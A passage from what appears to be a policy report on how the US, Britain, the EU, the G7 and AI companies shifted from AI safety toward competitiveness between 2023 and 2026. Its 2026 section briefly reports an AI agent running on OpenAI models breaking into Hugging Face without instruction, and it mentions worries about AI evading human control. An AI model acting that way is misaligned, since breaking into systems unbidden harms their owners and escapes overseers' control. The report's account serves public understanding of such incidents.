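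In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft EO 14110. Cruz's letter cites Politico's finding that they supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, and adds that the final order included all six recommendations that RAND's Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel. RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in the order. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that the House Science Committee also worried about RAND's influence on safety research at NIST.

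RAND clearly had influence, but section 4, the part of the order Cruz linked to it, deals mostly with weapons, cybersecurity and reports on very large models. Cruz accused RAND of helping to write a plan to control speech, but the anti-discrimination measures come later in the order. The EA network also did not get its most ambitious proposal. In April 2023 Alstott had circulated a plan to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties, but Biden's order contained no licensing. Trump promised to repeal the order two weeks before the RAND story appeared, so the story could have strengthened the case against the order but cannot have started it.

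The money gave people who feared catastrophe more jobs and more time with officials, but it is harder to show that it changed their opinions. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, while RAND takes in more than $300 million a year, so the 2023 grants were around 5% of its annual income. Donors also tend to pick people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner points out.

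Cruz also investigated outside funding of federal staff. In a 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows in AI posts at the National Security Council and two departments. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny brought from CSET to the White House, was paid differently. According to the Washington Examiner's documents, Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and noted that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law.

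Buchanan's best-known work in government was on the chip controls against China, which many conservatives supported. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that effective altruists and national security hawks tend to agree on these controls. Private money promoted the race with China as well as the fear of catastrophe. Eric Schmidt had chaired the commission that warned of China's rise in AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how his philanthropy also indirectly paid White House science staff while he was investing heavily in AI companies.

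### "Doomers" and regulatory capture

Critics call people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe "doomers". The word covers both campaigners who want to halt AI and founders of companies that build it, although the two groups disagree about what to do. The accusation of regulatory capture applies better to the founders, since campaigners have no product to protect. Cruz made this accusation in July 2024, when he said that AI companies exaggerate the danger, place former employees in government and then applaud the rules those people write.

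Sacks's October 2025 charge against Anthropic was a reply to an essay in which Jack Clark said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". In his 14 October post, Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

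The practical dispute was over state AI laws. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Anthropic had called a proposed federal ban on them "too blunt" and, after the ban failed, endorsed a California AI bill. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had publicly supported Harris, responded by aligning himself with Vice President JD Vance.

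The charge holds only if the rules burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. California's SB 53 fits that description badly, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies that earn over $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes almost every startup. Clark had also opposed licensing in 2023, saying it "looks like picking winners". The safety side was not obviously outspending its opponents either. Gizmodo cites $910,000 of lobbying by Anthropic, against more than $100 million that Silicon Valley firms had put into political committees to promote AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second covers many firms and is for election spending.

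The charge became more plausible in 2026, when leading companies proposed federal certification of their models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification, while startups would struggle.

Sacks kept up the argument after leaving his post as Trump's AI adviser. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without asking for anything in return, and that liability for harmful products would discipline them better than an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. In November Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Axios reported that Sacks again called the proposals "regulatory capture". Terry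 (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Some of the suspicion came from outside the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself. A compulsory wait would delay Anthropic, though it could also stop rivals from overtaking it.

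Sacks was more specific about an Anthropic-written bill that circulated in Congress in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. He had a point, because a well-funded startup can afford a training run of that size. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip of 2024, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run would take about 7 million chip-hours. That comes to $14 million at $2 an hour, and the cost falls as chips improve. Congress could meet the objection by adding a revenue test like California's.

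## The Vice President's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, nineteen days after Trump signed EO 14179, Vice President JD Vance repeated the complaints about censorship and regulatory capture to foreign leaders at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and this was Vance's first trip abroad in office. He told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

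### The setting

The Vice President's hosts had already moved away from the language of safety. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, ran the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and had replaced "safety" in its name with "action". According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, "action" meant above all the adoption of AI. Macron's envoy, Anne Bouverot, had promised a tone "neither catastrophising, nor naive", Fortune (2025) reported. France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its summit at about 100 people from 30 countries. France also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

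The evening before Vance spoke, Macron told investors that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "synchronize with the rest of the world" (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He also advertised France's nuclear power with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", a play on Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

The American delegation to the Paris summit, the year's main international meeting on AI, included Lynne Parker and Sriram Krishnan of the White House science office, but nobody from the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models for the US government. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the administration had cancelled trips by the institute's staff and other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments.

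### Four promises

In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, a speech of fifteen and a half minutes, Vance (2025) made four promises. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries' "partner of choice". The administration would avoid excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It would keep American AI free of ideological bias. And it would follow a "pro-worker growth path" so that AI would create jobs.

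On his first promise, Vance argued that the United States already had every part of the AI "stack", from chip design to applications. He specified design because factories in Taiwan made most of the advanced chips. He pledged that the most powerful systems would run on chips designed and manufactured in America, but this was a distant goal.

He then warned his audience about buying from anyone else. He said that authoritarian regimes had subsidised and exported cheap technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment", and that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Vance never named China, but he plainly meant it, as Hallam (2025) noted in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. DeepSeek had released its R1 model for free three weeks earlier, and Vance reminded his listeners that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product", a saying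 usually applied to American social networks.

The Vice President argued against regulation partly because he distrusted those who ask for it. He said the loudest demands often come from companies that already lead the market, so when "a massive incumbent" wants safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit.

Vance's European examples only partly support his argument. He complained that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation". The law's strictest duties apply only to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it burdens incumbents more than their challengers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, supports his argument better, because small firms also have to pay to comply with it. Vance did not mention the EU's AI Act, although its first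 bans had taken effect nine days earlier.

Vance thought that electricity and factories would decide who led in AI. He said the technology would depend on "the world of atoms", yet some of America's friends were losing their industry and removing reliable power from their grids. The complaint was an odd one to make in France because, by Macron's account, the country had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before.

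As an example of bias, Vance recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, a reference to Google's Gemini in 2024. He promised that AI developed in America would never restrict citizens' free speech, but did not explain how a government could ensure this without regulating the output of companies' models.

Vance's promise to workers reused two phrases from Biden's EO 14110. Biden had written that every worker should have "a seat at the table" as AI "creates new jobs and industries", and had named collective bargaining as one way to get it. Vance replaced collective bargaining with an obligation on government, business and labour organisations to work together. He also said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that almost all of its most immediate uses supplemented people's work. That same week, Anthropic published the first figures from its Economic Index,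 which classed 57% of the uses of its Claude model as helping people with tasks and 43% as doing the tasks for them. Automating a task does not necessarily eliminate a job, but the 43% figure is hard to reconcile with Vance's claim about immediate uses.

### Five uses of "safety"

Vance used the word "safety" five times in about 2,360 words. He first used it in his opening line, to say that he had not come to discuss it. He used it again when he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He used it twice more when he questioned the motives of incumbent companies that ask for "safety regulations". The last use was near the end, when he said that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters".

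That last sentence was a real concession, but he did not say which concerns he would keep. He had just told a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and said that AI, like the sword, was dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He did not discuss AI that fails or behaves in ways its makers did not intend anywhere in the speech. He used "risk" or "risks" only for things he thought people should be more willing to accept.

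Vance did take some dangers seriously. He accused foreign adversaries of using AI for censorship, surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and promised to block them, "full stop". These are all deliberate acts by hostile governments, so Vance was talking about security against enemies well before Trump wrote about it in EO 14409.

The Vice President did not use the word "dominance". He presented the United States to foreign governments as "the leader" and as a partner, which was more tactful than the wording of EO 14179 and probably better suited to selling them technology.

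### The declaration

Most of the governments in Paris signed a non-binding *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain had signed similar statements at the earlier summits but refused to sign this one. The Council of the European Union's version (2025) shows that EU delegations had a text by 7 February, so Vance's speech cannot have prompted the statement's wording.

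The signatories twice called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", the three adjectives in the title of Biden's order. They also praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They said little specific about safety, though CSIS exaggerated when it wrote that the concept seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. The signatories did not mention weapons or loss of control. In the paragraph on safety, the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", a subject that many Republicans already associated with censorship. Elsewhere they wanted to avoid "market concentration", which should have appealed to the Vice President, who was worried about incumbents.

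The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, a repost of a Financial Times report, cites an official from a signatory country who said the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS writes that they reportedly also disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech, but he asked for a set of international rules that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", which is consistent with these accounts.

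Britain said it agreed with much of the text but objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough on "harder questions" of national security, as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. Twycross (2025), a British minister, gave the same explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords in July. On this account, Britain found the declaration too weak, while the United States found it too ambitious. The Law Gazette described their reasons as "apparently" contrary.

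Britain's reasons for refusing were less clear. Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", and PYMNTS cites a government source who objected to language that Britain had been unable to change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

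### Reactions

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke immediately after Vance, who left without hearing her. In her prepared text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules for 450 million people in place of 27 national ones. "Safety is in the interest of business", she said, before promising to cut red tape. Trump made a similar case for uniform rules ten months later, when he signed his order against differing state AI laws.

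Macron also said he wanted less bureaucracy, but he defended regulation more directly. Free Malaysia Today's *Vance puts Europe, China on notice at AI summit* (2025) quotes him as calling global rules "the foundation, alongside innovation and acceleration" of AI that would last, and describes this as an apparent rebuff to Vance. Macron argued that people would reject AI if they could not trust it. Both men wanted AI to grow rapidly, but they disagreed about whether rules would help or hinder that growth.

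Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement published by the company. He agreed with Vance that democracies had to stay ahead and that governments should control the supply of chips. But he also wanted governments to help measure risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to require companies to be open about their safety plans. He expected AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. In a later podcast interview quoted by Reece (2025), he predicted that when people looked back in those years, some of those at the conference would "look like fools", though he did not say whom he meant.

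People who worked on catastrophic risks were disappointed mainly with the hosts. A week before the summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about 100 other experts had published the first International AI Safety Report, but most of the discussion of these risks took place at side events. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks, urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious. The United States also declined to sign, but for the opposite reason.

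The summit's critics disagreed about how much attention catastrophic risks deserved. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the declaration's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric centred on existential threats, though they too saw a missed opportunity for global governance.

American business groups welcomed the speech, which Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called a "much-needed paradigm shift". The free-market R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, praised it as a rejection of risk-averse European regulation that limits speech. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* for the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, saw it as a warning to the EU, large technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party.

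### What was new

France had already changed the summit's subject and Trump had already changed American policy, so calling the speech a "reset" gives it too much credit. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Financial Times that it was "a 180-degree turnaround" from the Biden administration. That description is accurate for safety and regulation, but much less so for chips, leadership or workers.

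The speech had no legal force, and most of what it added to EO 14179 concerned other countries. In the order, Trump had blamed American policies for holding back American AI. Vance extended the complaint to foreign governments that were reportedly considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and said America "cannot and will not accept that". He also asked those governments to buy American. The table compares his promises with the order and with later measures.

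| Vance's promise | In EO 14179? | Later measures |
|---|---|---|
| American technology as the standard | Partly; the order made dominance the aim but had no export plan | July 2025 order promoting exports of the "American AI stack", a package of chips, cloud services, models and applications |
| No excessive regulation | Yes, for federal policy; no mention of foreign rules | February 2025 memorandum on foreign digital taxes and rules; December 2025 order against state AI laws |
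| No ideological bias | Yes | July 2025 order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing |
| Growth for workers | No | April 2025 order on AI education; Action Plan proposal for a research hub on AI and jobs |

The speech did not necessarily cause the measures that followed it. Trump signed the February memorandum only ten days after Paris. It threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations on American technology companies, and he had been fighting France over its digital tax since 2019. Vance may simply have given Europeans early notice of a decision that was already coming.

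The administration did least for workers. Vance had promised them a guaranteed "seat at the table" in all major policy decisions, and an education order and a research hub fall well short of that. The administration also departed from his promise to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities". In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved customers in China its H200, an AI chip more powerful than any that American rules then allowed it to sell there.

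## Other governments turn from safety to competitiveness

Three days after Vance told his audience in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety, Britain took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI testing institute. In 2025 the European Union and the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, also gave more weight to growth and less to danger. Trump's administration wanted such changes, but some had begun while Biden was still president.

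### The G7's statements

In August 2025, Kraus compared the G7's statements on AI and found that their tone had returned to where it began. Between 2016 and 2018, leaders and ministers wrote mainly about the benefits of AI. They became more cautious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023, through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process, the group drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers, which includes testing whether their models could help make biological weapons or copy themselves. In 2024, the leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

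At their summit in Alberta in June 2025, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that never uses the word "safety". The full text (G7, 2025) confirms Kraus's count. "Safe" appears once, in the title of a 2024 plan for AI at work. The leaders mentioned privacy, human rights and the strain AI puts on power grids, but not weapons, fraud or loss of control.

The comparison exaggerates the change a little. The Hiroshima code was for companies that build advanced AI, while the 2025 statement was mostly about helping small businesses and public services use it. A document about using AI would cover biological weapons less, whenever it was written. The leaders also promised to publicise the system through which companies report how they follow the code. Still, they chose to write about adoption, and Kraus found that NATO governments made a similar choice that summer. Those governments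 wanted to "win the technology adoption race", and accepted that buying new technology faster would mean taking more risks.

### Britain renames its institute

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would continue to study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would also share a new team with the Home Office to research crimes such as fraud and the making of child abuse images.

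Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* wrongly reported that the institute was dropping "the risks of AI" along with bias and free speech. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee, citing the International AI Safety Report, that the country had to consider dangers "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In Paris, Vance had not discussed dangers from the models themselves. Kyle added that other parts of his department would continue the work on bias.

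Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Kraus points out that in 2023 the institute had pledged to study bias and misinformation, so it did give up some of the work it had promised. But the change moved one line of research and added a team, and did not change anyone's legal duties.

Britain's delay in passing an AI law mattered more. Labour had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill as they tried to align with Trump's administration. That is the most direct evidence of American influence on British policy, although ministers also feared that a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In November 2026 the country still had no law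 on frontier AI, as MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The institute depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

The European Commission had proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. A claimant normally has to prove that a company was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when only the company can examine the system. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presume the causal link unless the company disproved it.

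The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Vance spoke the same day, so the Commission must have prepared the decision before his speech. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes the withdrawal as part of a new emphasis on innovation and technological competition. People harmed by AI can still seek compensation under a separate 2024 directive on product liability, which treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

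The AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, took effect in stages from 2024. Its strictest rules for ordinary uses of AI apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess credit or control medical devices. The law requires makers of these systems to manage risks, check their data and let people oversee the systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties. The European Parliament agreed in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

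| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and AI-made content | August 2026 | In force; older systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks |
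| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the original law | In force since 2 December |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside products | August 2027 | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks and fine them. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

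The Commission started using these powers quickly. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is less certain whether the Commission has enough staff for this work. An official told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office employed 145 people, including 34 on compliance and 38 on AI safety.

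The EU therefore postponed its high-risk rules, which cover everyday uses where the harm is often discrimination, and began enforcing its rules on the most powerful models. Kyle had made a similar choice when he removed bias from the institute's work and kept weapons and cyberattacks. In both places "safety" became narrower, much as it did in Washington. But the EU delayed the high-risk rules rather than dropping them, and it added a ban after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok.

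### Japan and South Korea

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI research and use. The government can investigate harm and advise companies, and companies are expected to cooperate, but the law sets no fines. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is stricter. Companies must label AI-generated content and tell people when they use "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or lending. Developers must manage the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in Biden's EO 14110. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

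Kraus lists both laws as signs of a retreat from safety, quoting commentators who called the Korean one "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's AI Act. That comparison shows only that the Korean law is lighter than the EU's. Neither Japan nor South Korea had a general AI law before, so Korean companies now have more duties than they did in 2023. The timing also doesn't suggest that Trump was responsible. South Korea's National Assembly passed its law in December 2024, while Biden was still in office, and Japan's government had set up a panel to design its law in the summer of 2024.

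### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation and told the audience, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States nevertheless joined more than 80 countries, including China, in signing the final declaration, which was voluntary and contained few specific promises.

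The adjectives in the declaration may help explain why Washington could sign it.

| Text | Did the United States sign? | Kind of AI the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | No | "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| G7, June 2025 | Yes | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |

Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan all endorsed "safe" AI in Paris, but four months later they signed a G7 text in which "responsible" replaced "safe" in describing the AI they wanted. The five had clearly not turned against the word themselves. A G7 statement needs every member's agreement, so an American objection would explain the change. The texts cannot prove this, especially since Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign in Paris.

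The United States also declined to endorse the second International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the New Delhi summit, although it had backed the first. Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, said American officials had commented on drafts but would not sign the final version, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), relaying a TIME article. About 30 other countries supported the report.

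Many governments put growth first without prompting from Washington. Before an international meeting on AI governance in summer 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means developing the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

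### How much Washington caused

France is the clearest case against attributing the turn to competitiveness to American influence. In late 2023, while Biden was promoting AI safety, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act. They argued for self-regulation so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI". Kraus recounts that France had proposed extending the law to such models 18 months earlier.

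Mistral, a French company that had begun building general-purpose AI models, raised €105 million in June 2023. One of its co-founders was Cédric O, a former digital minister and an early member of Macron's party. O warned that compliance costs under the AI Act "could kill Mistral". France opposed binding duties for general-purpose models, but the final law kept them. The French government had already turned towards competitiveness, and it then planned the Paris summit and questioned the liability directive before Trump won the 2024 election.

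The EU's wish to simplify its laws also predates Trump's second term. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the AI Act delays, traces them to a request from European leaders in October 2024. The leaders were responding to reports on Europe's weak economy by two former Italian prime ministers, Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. The resulting programme covers farming, defence and the environment as well as AI. Another reason for the delays was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

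The United States did put pressure on Europe, though. Days after his inauguration, Trump called European fines on American technology companies "a form of taxation", and Kraus reports that the administration lobbied against putting the AI Act into effect. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American firms. The Commission proposed its delay three months later.

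Such threats sometimes worked. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission's new powers over AI companies under the AI Act still took effect on schedule a few weeks later. The threats may have made European officials more willing to delay the Act's high-risk rules, but they did not stop the part of the law that applies most directly to American AI companies.

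America's lead in AI probably influenced other governments more than its lobbying did. Kraus cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025 and China 15%. Governments such as France's and Japan's could reasonably fear that strict rules would leave them further behind both countries. They would have had the same fear under Biden or Kamala Harris, although Trump's threats gave them more reason to dislike depending on American companies.

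### Concern returns in 2026

Other governments began to worry about AI again in the spring of 2026 because Anthropic's Mythos model could find software flaws that threatened banks and public services everywhere. Trump began to worry at about the same time and for the same reason. At the G7 summit in Evian in June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a working session with the leaders. The leaders asked finance ministers and central banks to discuss the "potential risks" of AI, and asked cybersecurity experts to share more information (*Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth*, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen argued for testing AI, saying "We test planes before flying them" (quoted in *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit*).

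Competitiveness remained on the agenda at the G7 summit. Three days earlier, American restrictions on two Anthropic models had led the company to cut off users worldwide. Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this made the other members more determined to build their own AI. They also wanted better access to American models, and iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to provide it.

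Alarm grew in July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being told to. By October, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries were calling, with the EU's support, for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance. Like Macron at the Paris summit, she argued that good regulation creates the trust that innovation depends on.

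Britain changed its tone the most. In October its government said it would consider new legal protections against AI systems that evade human control, and ways to report near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). On 29 November experts at the AI Security Institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction.

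Burnham wants the G20, which includes China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs it in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his principles, which include human control, openness about risks and checks by independent experts. His government budgeted another £500 million for projects including testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

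The word "safety" had returned to British speeches less than two years after Kyle removed it from the institute's name, but Burnham was asking companies to cooperate without requiring it. In September, more than 70 members of Parliament asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). A G20 compact would also need the consent of the United States, whose delegation in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI.

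## How AI companies used the argument from China

As governments changed how they talked about AI, the companies they hoped to regulate did too. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked US senators to license the most capable AI models. In May 2025, at a hearing about how to beat China, he told senators that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

### Altman's two hearings

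Altman first testified on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of ability, and internal and external testing before release (SiliconANGLE, 2023). GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes a licensing agency as his "number one" recommendation, but the phrase was less emphatic than it looks because he was listing the points of a three-point plan. The other two were safety standards and independent audits.

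When a senator asked in 2023 what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman answered that it might slow American industry while China or someone else made faster progress. At the time, he still wanted an agency and thought this risk was a reason to design it carefully.

Two years later the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, writes that Altman and executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave urged a hands-off approach. Cruz asked how much it would harm America's chances in the race to copy the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process. "I think that would be disastrous", Altman replied, according to an unofficial transcript by Coconote. Cruz's question already contained most of the argument, and few executives would defend a process described as heavy-handed. Altman also said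 he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". But he had earlier supported a licensing agency, which would require approval before release, so he had reversed his position on the main point.

*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's comparison of the two hearings and includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Fear of China cannot fully explain the reversal, since Altman had also expressed that fear in 2023. DeepSeek had made Chinese competition look much closer by 2025, but the president and the committee had also changed.

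### What the companies asked for in March 2025

The White House invited public comments on the AI Action Plan in early 2025 and received more than 10,000. Anthropic replied on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google a week later. All three companies presented their requests as ways to keep America's lead in AI.

| Subject | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Relief for companies that cooperate with the federal government | Federal law to override them | No request |
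| Copyright | Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Exceptions for publicly available material | No request |
| Energy | Special zones with faster permits | More power and faster permits | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027 |
| Chip exports | Easy sales to allies, none to China | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies | Tighter controls, including on sales through third countries |
| Testing | Voluntary, through one federal office | Technical standards led by industry | A stronger government programme for national security tests |

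Meta, which gives away the parameters of its Llama models, argued that American open-weight models would keep the world from relying on Chinese ones. It asked the government not to restrict open-weight models and to treat training on public data as lawful. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, wanted federal law to override state rules on building models.

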